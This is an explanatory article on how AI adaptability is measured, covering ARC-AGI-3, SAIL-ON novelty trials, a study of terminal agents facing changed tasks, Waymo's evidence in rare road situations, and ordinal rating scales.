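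Another oddity is that low reasoning effort scored worse than none with the standard harness. Perhaps a model that cannot reason privately writes more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. But ARC Prize runs each test only once, so chance could explain some of this difference, and it could certainly explain the small differences between the adapter scores.

The Next Web also criticises the comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which spread widely at the launch, including in its own coverage. The two scores come from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

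The better score depends on what a buyer or researcher wants to know. The foundation defends the standard harness as a minimal interface that is the same for everyone, and it believes that a future general intelligence should manage with it. But the harness favours models that are good at deciding what to write down. The foundation's human testers had no notepad, but they also didn't forget their reasoning after every move, as models do in the standard harness. The adapter score therefore seems the fairer comparison with people when testing whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game. The standard score is more useful for judging how well a model works when it has only its own notes to rely on.

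Contest entries run offline, so their designers supply the memory. Frieder describes an entry in which an open model tries short batches of moves to test its guesses about a game. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, which it can read after the earlier conversation is gone. The system does not train on the test games, so everything it learns during a game is kept in the conversation and the files. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

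### What a near-perfect score measures

The best models contradicted the foundation's expectation that AI systems would need many more moves than people even after they could win. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This efficiency barely affects the score, because a level finished in half the baseline number of actions earns no more than one finished in 13% fewer, and no game can score above 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the test as saturated, which is true of the adapter scores, but the best score with the standard harness is still 81.2%.

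The comparison with people also depends on counting only moves. The foundation paid its testers to attend and gave them a $5 bonus for each game they finished, however many moves they took. They had about 20 minutes per game, so trying something was often quicker than thinking it through. A model loses no points for writing pages of reasoning before each move.

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, compared with about $13 per attempted game for a human tester before bonuses. All twelve of Astra's runs exceeded the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

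Astra's notes give some idea of how it learned. It invented a compact notation for each game to record positions, the effects of controls and the next steps of a plan. In a separate trial where it could also run code, it built a small library of programs for tu93. The first found a way through the maze, and later ones dealt with fighting and the moving patrols. Another program checked Astra's predictions against what happened in the game. This is close to the model-building that Ying and colleagues treat as the mark of adaptation. ARC Prize picked these examples from many runs, so they don't establish how consistently Astra works this way.

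Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much Astra had practised on similar games. The foundation anticipated this problem and said that official scores should, as far as possible, discount systems trained on large numbers of imitation games. Yet it has published the software that runs the games, at more than 2,000 frames per second, so developers can easily build and play imitations. The private games work differently from the public ones, so the imitations would have to cover a wide range of mechanics to prepare a system for them. Astra may have used few moves because it learned quickly, because it had practised at length on related games, or both.

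### A test that separates knowledge from learning

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) also used unfamiliar games to test an agent, AdA. The agent moved around simulated three-dimensional rooms where objects could combine according to rules it might have to discover. It was given its goal, which makes the task easier than ARC-AGI-3 in one respect. But it tried each task repeatedly, so the researchers could separate what it could already do from what it learned. They also knew what it had practised, because they had generated its training tasks.

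ARC-AGI-3 allows one attempt per game, and its action count includes both the moves a player makes to learn the rules and those it makes to win. The foundation also estimates the fewest moves a fully informed person would need, which gives some idea of how many moves people use to explore. Letting models play each private game a second time would give a similar estimate for them. A model that was just as efficient on both attempts would have had little left to learn after the first.

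AdA's test also has a weakness, because its new tasks came from the same generated family as its training tasks and so were new combinations of familiar parts. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 were designed individually, and their designers tried to make them unlike existing games and unlike each other. They are probably more novel to a typical model than AdA's test tasks were to AdA, but nobody can measure by how much.

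In a more casual example from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a commercial game released after the model's training data cutoff. The model couldn't have practised on that game, but it may have been familiar with the first *Slay the Spire*, so the result is weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar rules than the release date suggests.

### Plans for ARC-AGI-4

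ARC Prize accepts that ARC-AGI-3 leaves out much of what makes the real world difficult. The games are deterministic (the same action in the same situation always has the same result), and each has a fixed goal. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Automatically checking whether an idea is new and good will be much harder than detecting when a player has won a level.

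## Agents whose environment changes during the task

Adaptability also matters when a task changes after an agent has learned to do it well. Unlike a player starting an ARC-AGI-3 game, this agent has habits to unlearn. Testers can let an agent work until its results are steady, change one thing without announcing it, and keep recording. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) gives an example from Monopoly, in which half the properties suddenly cost five to ten times as much. An agent that keeps buying as before soon goes bankrupt.

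### The SAIL-ON programme

From 2019 to 2023, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded the largest effort of this kind, SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), the programme treated a change as novel if it violated a stated or unstated assumption in the agent's model of the world.

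Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, look back on the programme. They point out that the people who designed an agent had often also designed its tests, so the surprises in those tests were not really surprises. SAIL-ON therefore gave the two jobs to different people. Ten teams built agents, while six others invented the changes and kept them secret. The test domains included Monopoly, a Minecraft-like world called Polycraft, the shooting game ViZDoom, and Science Birds, a research version of Angry Birds. By the end, every agent had to cope with eight types of change in three domains, and with a military scenario. Holder and colleagues illustrate the types with chess:

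| What changes | Example in chess |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares |
| Interactions | A piece that captures another also disappears |
| Environment | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
| Goals | A player wins by capturing one piece of each type |
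| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

The list helps testers avoid trying only one kind of surprise. It doesn't rank changes by difficulty, and Holder and colleagues say nobody has found a clear way to measure difficulty in advance.

### The recovery curve

*Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems* (Pinto, Renz and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial procedure. An agent trained on the ordinary game plays a series of games. At a point the agent cannot predict, the testers introduce a change that lasts until the end of the series. After each game, the agent reports its estimated probability that the game has changed. After the series, the testers reset the agent and begin another trial. They also test a baseline agent, which plays the ordinary game well but has no special means of handling change.

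If the testers plot performance against the number of games played, the line runs level at first and drops when the change arrives. If the agent adapts, the line climbs again and levels off. The curve and the agent's reports give five quantities:

- **Detection delay** is the number of games between the change and the agent's first report of it.
- A **false alarm** is a report of a change before there has been one.
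- The **initial drop** is the fall in performance just after the change.
- **Recovery time** is the number of games until performance returns to a chosen level, such as 90% of what it was.
- **Final performance** is the level at the end of the trial. It can exceed the old level if the change makes the game easier.

SAIL-ON's later evaluations used two formulas for reaction. In both, P is average performance, α is the tested agent and β is the baseline agent:

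reaction performance = P_α,after / P_β,before

task improvement = P_α,after / (P_α,after + P_β,after)

Reaction performance is 1 when the agent does as well after the change as the baseline agent did before it. Task improvement is 0.5 when the two agents do equally well after the change. Testers calculate both measures over all the games after the change and over the first tenth of them. They also calculate task improvement over the last tenth.

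The separate calculations matter because an average can hide a recovery. Suppose agents A and B and the baseline agent all win 80% of their games before a change, then play 100 more:

| Games after the change | A's wins (%) | B's wins (%) | Baseline agent's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 21–40 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| 41–60 | 60 | 70 | 40 |
| 61–80 | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| 81–100 | 60 | 80 | 40 |
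| Average | 60 | 60 | 40 |

Agents A and B have the same overall reaction performance (60/80, or 0.75) and the same overall task improvement (60/100, or 0.6). But over the first ten games, A's reaction performance is 0.75 and B's is 0.25. Over the last ten, A's task improvement is 0.6 and B's is 0.67. B returns to its old level after 60 games and A never does, although none of SAIL-ON's measures gives recovery time directly.

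Agent A is robust and agent B adapts, and the better choice depends on how long the change lasts. Over 40 games, A wins 60% and B wins 35%. If both then kept the win rates they had reached by the end of those games, over 200 games A would still win 60% and B would win 70%.

### Counting detections and false alarms

Pinto and colleagues count a trial as correctly detected only if the agent reports the change after it happens and raises no false alarm beforehand. They chose this rule because ordinary accuracy can mislead. Their trials in Science Birds had 10 to 20 game levels before the change and 100 after it, so an agent that always reported a change would be right on 83% to 91% of levels without detecting anything. One real agent had 93% accuracy on a particular change but raised a false alarm in 16% of its trials.

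Under the strict rule, small error rates also have large effects. An agent that wrongly reports a change in 2% of ordinary games has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in 15 games. A method for detecting change may therefore score well on a general measure but be a poor choice for such a trial. Feeney and colleagues (2023) found in *NovelCraft* that the methods with the best overall scores at spotting new objects in Polycraft images could do worse than simpler ones when avoiding false alarms mattered most.

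Detecting a change is most useful when the agent can stop safely. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes SAIL-ON's military scenario, in which an agent earned 1 point for completing its mission and half a point for correctly detecting the change and aborting.

### Noticing a change and coping with it

Holder and colleagues draw lessons from SAIL-ON's overall results but don't give the results themselves. How well agents coped with a change did not depend directly on how accurately they detected it, because some agents played in a way that the change hardly affected. Being able to describe a change also did little to help agents adapt to it.

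In Pinto and colleagues' experiments, for example, an agent called B correctly detected one change in all 50 trials, after missing it for about eight levels on average. By the end of the trials it was scoring far better than the baseline agents (0.74, where 0.5 means equal). Pinto and colleagues conclude that it had adapted, but its scores were no better in the last ten levels than in the first ten, and for most of those first ten it had not yet reported the change. Its advantage probably came from how it already played, unless it adjusted its play before it was confident enough to report the change.

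In Monopoly, an independent evaluator ran trials of 100 games in which each agent faced three baseline opponents. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports one agent's results with three kinds of change. A class change adds a new kind of thing, such as a building other than a house or hotel. An attribute change alters a property of something familiar, such as a price. A representation change alters how the game appears to the agent. The evaluator's labels for difficulty are in the first column:

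| Change | Detection accuracy (%) | Agent's wins (%) | Best competitor's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 76.5 | 63.6 |
| Class, easy | 40 | 71.1 | 58.4 |
| Class, hard | 48 | 28.9 | 43.2 |
| Attribute, medium | 90 | 94.4 | 68.5 |
| Attribute, hard | 75 | 61.5 | 46.2 |
| Representation, easy | 52 | 75.0 | 58.4 |
| Representation, hard | 32 | 81.6 | 67.7 |

The agent detected hard class changes more often than hard representation changes, yet after the hard class changes it won barely more than the 25% expected of four equal players. It won more often after hard representation changes than after easy ones, so the difficulty labels poorly predicted how much a change would lower its win rate. After medium attribute changes it won 94.4% of games, well above its 76.5% in the ordinary game. Those changes probably made the game easier for it, so this result is little evidence of its ability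 to recover.

The most detailed results come from Polycraft, where an agent gathers materials to build a pogo stick while a rival competes for them. *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds* (Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports tests with 288 changes to the game. Each change had three trials of 50 games and took effect after the first 5 to 20 games of each trial. The basic agent correctly detected 96% of the changes to relations, such as traders appearing in different places, but then built the pogo stick in only 48% of games. It detected 61% of the changes to other characters' actions and built the pogo stick in 94% of games.

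In one case the rival began to collect diamonds first, which could leave none for the agent. The basic agent never detected the change but did fairly well, because its plan happened to start with diamonds. In another case, the agent could get rubber only by breaking the tap it had fixed to a tree. It usually gave up, because its method for trying variations of a failed action did not cover actions involving two objects. It succeeded only when the rival chopped down the tree. The agent then broke the tap to move it to another tree, and found rubber in its inventory.

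Goel and colleagues also added two components, one that models other characters' behaviour and one that learns new actions by trial and error. With both, the agent detected more changes than the basic version (88.7% against 83.3%) but completed fewer tasks (61.9% against 64.4%). Goel and colleagues suspect that the components interfered with each other. The learning component's experiments altered the other characters' behaviour, which the modelling component then flagged as another change to investigate. With only one run of each version, the 2.5-point drop in task completion could also be due to chance.

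These agents were built to handle such changes, and they predate today's language-model agents. *Coltrane*, a 2025 paper about an agent tested in Monopoly and ViZDoom, reports that the agent's performance after a change returned to its earlier level and sometimes exceeded it. Holder and colleagues report that people still did better than the agents on *NovPhy* (2023), a set of altered physics puzzles in Science Birds.

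Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, argue that an agent should get better at handling surprises as it meets more of them, much as an immune system does. SAIL-ON's procedure also could not show this improvement, because the reset after each trial made the agent forget every earlier change.

### Language models at the command line

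*When Successful Strategies Fail*, published in September 2026, applies the idea to language models that type commands into a computer terminal. The change is in place from the start of each attempt, so the habits it disrupts come from the model's training, not from earlier rounds of the test. The study compares attempts at the original and changed versions of a task and uses the logs to find where the agent went wrong, but it does not produce a recovery curve.

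GPT-5.5 did most of the work of creating the changes. It first tried each task eight times. If at least one attempt succeeded, it listed the assumptions behind the solutions, for example that a certain folder is writable. It then proposed changes to what the agent sees, what it can do, what it is allowed to do or how the system responds, each of which would break one assumption. The instructions and the standard for success stayed the same. A change had to pass four checks:

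1. A solution written for the changed version works.
2. The original reference solution fails.
3. GPT-5.5 solves the changed version at least once in eight new attempts.
4. According to GPT-5.5's reading of the logs, every successful attempt adapted to the change, and no attempt tried to cheat.

The final test had 345 pairs of tasks from three collections. Seven models made five attempts at each version, with at most 32 turns per attempt. Average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4% on the first collection, from 63.6% to 37.6% on the second and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the third. The logs of the first collection also show how often each model repeated an approach that had already failed:

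| Model | Success on original tasks (%) | Success on changed tasks (%) | Changed-task attempts with a repeated failure (%) | Chance that one repeat leads straight to another (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 9.8 | 9 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 | 74.7 | 18.1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 17.4 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 15.2 | 50 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 | 35.5 | 40.7 | 45 |
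| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 27.8 | 40 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 | 23.6 | 28.1 | 35 |

GPT-5.4-mini scored 5 points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but 12 points lower on the changed ones. It rarely repeated a failed approach, but once it did, it had an even chance of doing so again. In one task it had to start a server in the background, and the researchers had blocked nohup, a command often used for this. In one attempt it read the error log, started the server without nohup and finished the job. In another it kept trying launch commands that included nohup and never got the server running.

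Some changes produced no error message. In one task, the agent had to count warnings in log files that the researchers had saved in a different text encoding, so an ordinary search found nothing. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 treated the zero counts as suspicious, but it repeated the search and then reported that the logs contained no warnings. Other failures came from stopping too early. Mistral-Large-3 ended 31% of its attempts straight after a step that failed or only partly worked, and GPT-5.5 ended 14% that way.

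Weaker models often noticed that something was wrong. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both recognised the change as unexpected in about 80% of attempts. GPT-5.5 identified the cause in 78.5% of attempts and found a working alternative in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort and Grok ran without reasoning. More reasoning can help a lot, and GPT-5.4-mini's success on changed tasks rose from 41.5% at low effort to 61.9% at high effort. But DeepSeek also ran without reasoning and did almost as well as GPT-5.5.

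As in many tests with altered questions, the changed tasks may also have been harder in themselves. To check this, the researchers ran a third version of each task in the first collection, with instructions that disclosed the change but not how to handle it. Disclosure recovered 72% of the lost performance on average, ranging from 59% to 82% depending on the model. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover and diagnose the change. The rest came from the changed task being harder even for a model that knew about the change.

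The researchers chose the final pairs to include changes that had caused small, medium and large drops in two other models. A different mixture would have given a different average drop, so the average is not a failure rate for ordinary use.

GPT-5.5 also rated the realism of each change, scoring from 1 to 5 how likely it was to occur in practice and how faithfully the test reproduced it. Likelihood averaged 3.77, with 72% of the changes scoring 4 or 5, and faithfulness averaged 4.44. The same model had invented the changes, and the study kept only one rating of each, so there is no way to tell how many of the 4s would have been 3s on a second rating. The ratings helped to balance the selection of tasks but did not decide whether a change passed the checks.

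### New, relevant and solvable

A test of this kind measures adaptation only if the change is new to the agent, matters to the task, and leaves the task solvable. These requirements are in tension. A very strange change is likely to be new to the agent but may make the task impossible, while a mild one may make no difference.

SAIL-ON focused on novelty. Keeping the changes secret from developers was a strong protection against agents being tailored to the tests, but Holder and colleagues acknowledge that it made results hard for outside reviewers to verify. The secrecy was also incomplete in the Polycraft tests. Goel and colleagues knew 216 of the 288 changes while developing their agent, and their overall averages combine known and hidden changes.

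Relevance was less certain, and *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) acknowledges that a change to Monopoly may have no substantial effect. The evaluators could check whether a change lowered an ordinary agent's performance, and in Polycraft their comparison agent did much worse after the changes. But relevance also depends on the agent, as the lucky diamond plan shows. Solvability is hard to establish when every agent fails, though in the rubber task the rival's accident proved that a solution existed.

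The terminal study's checks do much better at ensuring that the changes are relevant and the tasks solvable. The changes target GPT-5.5's assumptions, but all seven models encountered the changed part of the system in at least 90% of attempts. Requiring GPT-5.5 to succeed at least once guarantees that a capable agent can solve the task. It also favours GPT-5.5 in the comparison, because the researchers discarded any change after which it had failed eight times.

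The evidence that the changes were new to the models is weak. One change added a stray Windows line ending to a script, which stopped it from running. Programmers have complained about this problem online for decades, so a model trained on the web has probably read about it. The study's realism scale conflicts with novelty because its top score for likelihood goes to documented or widely recognised failures, which are the ones a model is most likely to know. The study therefore tests whether a model can diagnose a fault that is unexpected but may be familiar, which is still useful to anyone who runs such agents.

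Training on changed tasks can further improve an agent's success on them. The researchers in the terminal study first trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 ordinary tasks. In the first collection, its success rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on original tasks, but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on changed tasks. When they replaced half of the training tasks with changed versions, success on changed tasks reached 27.6%, and success on original tasks stayed about the same. The model may have learned to investigate errors. It may instead have learned the kinds of change that GPT-5.5 tends to invent, since GPT-5.5 created the changes for both training and testing. On the second collection, which had different tasks but changes from the same source, success rose from 2.7% to 4.1%.

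## Driving software in rare road situations

Testers can add surprises to a game or a computer terminal at will, but on public roads they have to wait for surprises to happen, and the most dangerous ones are rare. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes two crashes that shut down driverless-car programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, a situation that a fleet could drive for years without meeting again.

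### What mileage can show

Suppose a car's fatality rate is F deaths per mile. Its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n, which is close to e^(−Fn) when F is small. This chance is 5% when F ≈ 3/n, so after n miles without a death, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers in America, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would require enough driving to observe about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Safer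 cars would have to drive even further for an equally precise estimate, because deaths would be rarer. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million, but their figure applies only if there are no deaths and the system stays the same, and Waymo's total covers many software releases. Waymo considers the total too small for a separate comparison of fatal crashes.

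One researcher objects in the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that this calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, so safe miles add to confidence they already have. The researcher accepts that strong claims are still hard to prove, and that the result depends heavily on their initial confidence.

Mileage is even less informative about any one kind of rare situation. If a situation arises once in a million miles, 275 million miles will include about 275 examples, and a car that handles them all probably fails in less than 1.1% of such cases. If it arises once in 100 million miles, there will be about three examples, and a car that fails in 63% of such cases still has a 5% chance of handling all three.

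### Staged, simulated and recorded situations

On a closed course, engineers can stage a situation such as a dummy moving out from behind a parked van. The car and the road surface are real. But the engineers decide which situations count as rare, so the test includes only those they have thought of and can stage safely.

Simulation allows far more repetitions and more dangerous events. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The rare situations here are ones that have already killed someone. This makes the test relevant to road deaths, but it leaves out situations that people handle easily and software does not.

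A third method is to search recorded driving for unusual events. These events really happened, and the logs give some idea of how often. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is a public Waymo dataset built this way for software that plans a path directly from camera images.

An automated search used rules for eleven categories, including construction zones, cyclists, debris and special vehicles. From a sample of 6,391,012 miles, it selected 6,888, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, which gives the 0.03% that the paper uses as its criterion for "long-tail" driving. That is about one mile in 3,000, so someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would cover about three such miles. Human drivers average 92 million miles per death, so most of these situations are far more common than the events in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The 0.03% figure covers all the categories together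 and does not show how rare any one situation is.

The rules relied on labels that Waymo's software had already attached to the logs, such as detected objects and predicted movements, so the search could miss objects that the software had overlooked. Xu and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to score the rarity of scenes in the new dataset and older ones from 0 to 100. The new dataset scored higher throughout, but they had also used Gemini to find some of its scenes, so the check is not fully independent.

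The dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, of which 1,505 are for testing. Xu and colleagues give the total as about 12 hours, but segments of that length would add up to about 22 hours. A model receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent movement and an instruction to go left, right or straight on, and has to plan the next five seconds of driving.

### Why one recorded path is a poor standard

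Researchers often score a driving plan by its average distance from the path that the recorded car took. Suppose a sofa is lying in the lane and the recorded driver passed two metres to the left of it. Passing two metres to the right may be just as safe, but that path is four metres from the recorded one. A path straight into the sofa is only two metres away, so it gets a better score.

Simulators can count collisions, but this requires modelling where everything is and how it will move, which is hard for something like a flock of birds. One common simulator score also heavily penalises leaving the road, although swerving partly off it may be the right response in an emergency.

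Xu and colleagues asked trained raters to score several paths a car could take. A rater first finds the moment when the car has to decide what to do. Software generates up to 64 paths from that moment and narrows them to about a dozen, from which the rater picks three, including at least one good one. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficient progress. Raters can deduct more when a path has several faults.

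A model's plan earns points for being close to a rated path. The score from each path is

s · 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)

Here s is the path's rating, and d is the distance between plan and path divided by the distance allowed, measured either sideways or lengthwise, whichever gives the larger ratio. At 25 miles per hour or more, the plan may be up to 1 metre to the side of the path and 4 metres ahead or behind after three seconds, and up to 1.8 and 7.2 metres after five. At lower speeds, these limits shrink by up to half. At each of the two times, the model receives the highest of its scores against the three paths, and its Rater Feedback Score is the average of the two results. Any score below 4 is raised to 4.

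For example, if after three seconds a plan is 1.5 metres to the side of a path rated 10, it earns 3.2 points for that moment. If it is within the limits after five seconds, it earns 10 points for that moment, and the final score is 6.6.

This measure rewards more than one good plan, but it can still penalise a safe plan that no rater considered. Such a plan may score 4, the same as a plan that turns right when every rated path turns left, or one that exactly follows a path rated 2. The published deductions are also surprisingly small. A path with a single safety fault keeps 8 points, and so does a safe path that brakes unnecessarily and makes slow progress.

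The best system that Xu and colleagues describe averaged 7.99, and several others scored between 7.5 and 7.8. A system could average 8 by matching a path rated 8 every time, or by scoring 10 in two thirds of situations and 4 in the rest, which would be much more worrying.

Xu and colleagues report that the score rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as they trained a model on rare situations, gave it more cameras and let it make several attempts at each plan. They offer this as evidence that the score measures driving quality. The changes to the model should improve its driving, so the result is encouraging, but the gain is small and nobody tested the plans on a road. They also found that, across 19 entries, the new score correlated only mildly with distance from the recorded path. The two measures therefore differ, but this result doesn't show which one better predicts safe driving.

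The test also ends once the system produces a plan. The car never moves in response, so the score cannot measure whether the system would notice a poor first reaction and recover from it.

### Average safety and exceptions

Waymo's average safety record is good. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research group, reached a similar conclusion from reports of crashes between 2021 and 2024. They counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06.

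Teoh and colleagues caution that the result may not hold in new locations, and that a lower crash rate than people's is not enough to make a car "safe", since the human rate includes drunk and distracted drivers. Their data also include too few of the less common crashes to estimate those rates precisely. Waymo's cars had three collisions with cyclists, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.7 times the human one. More miles can reduce this uncertainty, and by June 2026 Waymo could report 86% fewer injury crashes involving cyclists.

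Crash databases do not record how unusual a situation was, so more miles of driving will not easily show how well the software handles rare situations. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across another car's path made up a smaller share of the driverless cars' crashes. These categories describe how the vehicles were moving, so a crash during an ordinary turn is counted with one during a turn around a burning lorry.

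Waymo argues that its crash rates would be higher if its cars could not handle many of the challenging situations that people face. This argument is convincing for situations that its fleet meets regularly, such as a pedestrian appearing from behind a parked car, but much weaker for rare ones. If a fault in some unusual situation caused one additional injury crash every 10 million miles, Waymo's rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77 injury crashes per million miles, which is still 80% below the human benchmark of 3.77.

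Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers leaves out some failures. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway crash in which an SUV tried to drive around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The comparison excludes this crash because it covers only surface streets. It also excludes surface-street crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, to match police data, which omit vehicles that nobody hit. In uncommon situations the cars can request information from a human agent, so the record partly reflects those agents' judgement.

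School buses are the clearest case of driving software performing well on average but failing in one kind of situation. American drivers must stop when a school bus displays flashing red lights. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo finished updating its software in November 2025. A year later, the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after it. Waymo's mileage has also grown quickly, so that count doesn't prove the update was useless. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software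 fix stopped its*, so a crash rate would not reveal the problem.

### The next unlisted situation

A car may still fail in a rare situation that its developer has identified. The published criteria for Waymo's 2025 dataset include road closures at construction sites and flooded roads. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, 2026). The company also suspended service in Atlanta after its cars failed to cope with floods (Claims Journal, *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds*, 2026).

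Xu and colleagues give no score for Waymo's deployed software, so these incidents do not show that a high score on the dataset fails to predict good driving. The paper also does not compare any system's score with its later performance on the road. Without that comparison, a high score is evidence only about the collected situations and others like them.

Some cities appear only in the test set, so the dataset offers a limited test of generalisation, but the situations in those cities still belong to the same eleven categories. A more demanding test would exclude one category, such as construction zones, from training and measure performance on it, much as WILDS tested tumour classifiers on a hospital absent from their training data. Repeating this for each category would show how well a system handles kinds of situation missing from its training examples, although every category would still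 come from a predefined list.

Statisticians can estimate how much a list of surprises on the road leaves out. The Good-Turing method, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind as the share of recorded surprises whose kind has appeared only once. If a fleet has logged 1,000 surprises and 200 of them were one-offs, the next has about a one in five chance of being new. The estimate depends on how finely the surprises are divided into kinds, and it assumes that the roads stay the same. It also gives only the frequency of new situations, not how the cars will respond to them.

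## What a scale of five or six levels can record

Every test described so far counts something, such as correct answers, moves in a game or crashes per million miles. Experts, or language models acting as judges, can instead read a description of each level and decide which one fits a system or task. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has experts rate AI on five levels, and the ADeLe scales are used to rate from 0 to 5 how much of an ability a task demands. Judges can weigh evidence that no single test covers, but fewer arithmetic operations are valid on their ratings than on ordinary numbers.

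### Order without distance

In 1932 a British scientific association appointed a committee to decide whether anyone could measure human sensation. Its 19 members still disagreed in their final report, eight years later. The real dispute, according to Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, was about what counts as measurement. He proposed to include any assignment of numbers by a rule, and to distinguish four types of scale:

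| Scale | Information in the numbers | Example | Changes that lose no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Football shirt numbers | Any new labels, one for each old label |
| Ordinal | Also more or less | Hardness of minerals | Any new numbers in the same order |
| Interval | Also the size of differences | Temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant |
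| Ratio | Also ratios | Length | Multiplying by a positive constant |

Rating levels are normally ordinal, so the step from 3 to 4 may differ in size from the step from 2 to 3. Averaging the ratings treats the steps as equal, and Stevens warned that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal.

Suppose five experts rate two systems. System A gets 3, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and system B gets 2, 2, 4, 4 and 4. A averages 3.0 and B averages 3.2, so B looks more adaptable. But if level 4 is really only half a step above level 3, it is worth 3.5, and B's average is

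(2 + 2 + 3.5 + 3.5 + 3.5) / 5 = 2.9

Now A comes first. The order reverses whenever level 4 is worth less than about 3.67, and the ratings don't show what it is worth.

Some comparisons do not depend on how far apart the levels are. If B had received 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4, it would rank above A whatever the spacing, because no expert would have rated it below A. The spacing also does not change which level is the median (the middle rating). In the original example, the median is 3 for A and 4 for B. But B's median would still be 4 if the two experts who gave it a 2 had given it a 1, so the median does not reflect all of the evidence.

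Because the steps between levels can be unequal, a system that rises from level 2 to level 3 one year and from level 3 to level 4 the next may have improved far more in one year than in the other.

### The dispute over averages

Stevens did not want to ban averages of ordinal data, because they often lead to useful results. *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the “laws” of statistics* (Norman, 2010) defends them more strongly. It cites studies going back to the 1930s in which standard methods, such as regression, worked well on ordinal ratings, and concludes that researchers can use these methods without worrying about getting a wrong answer.

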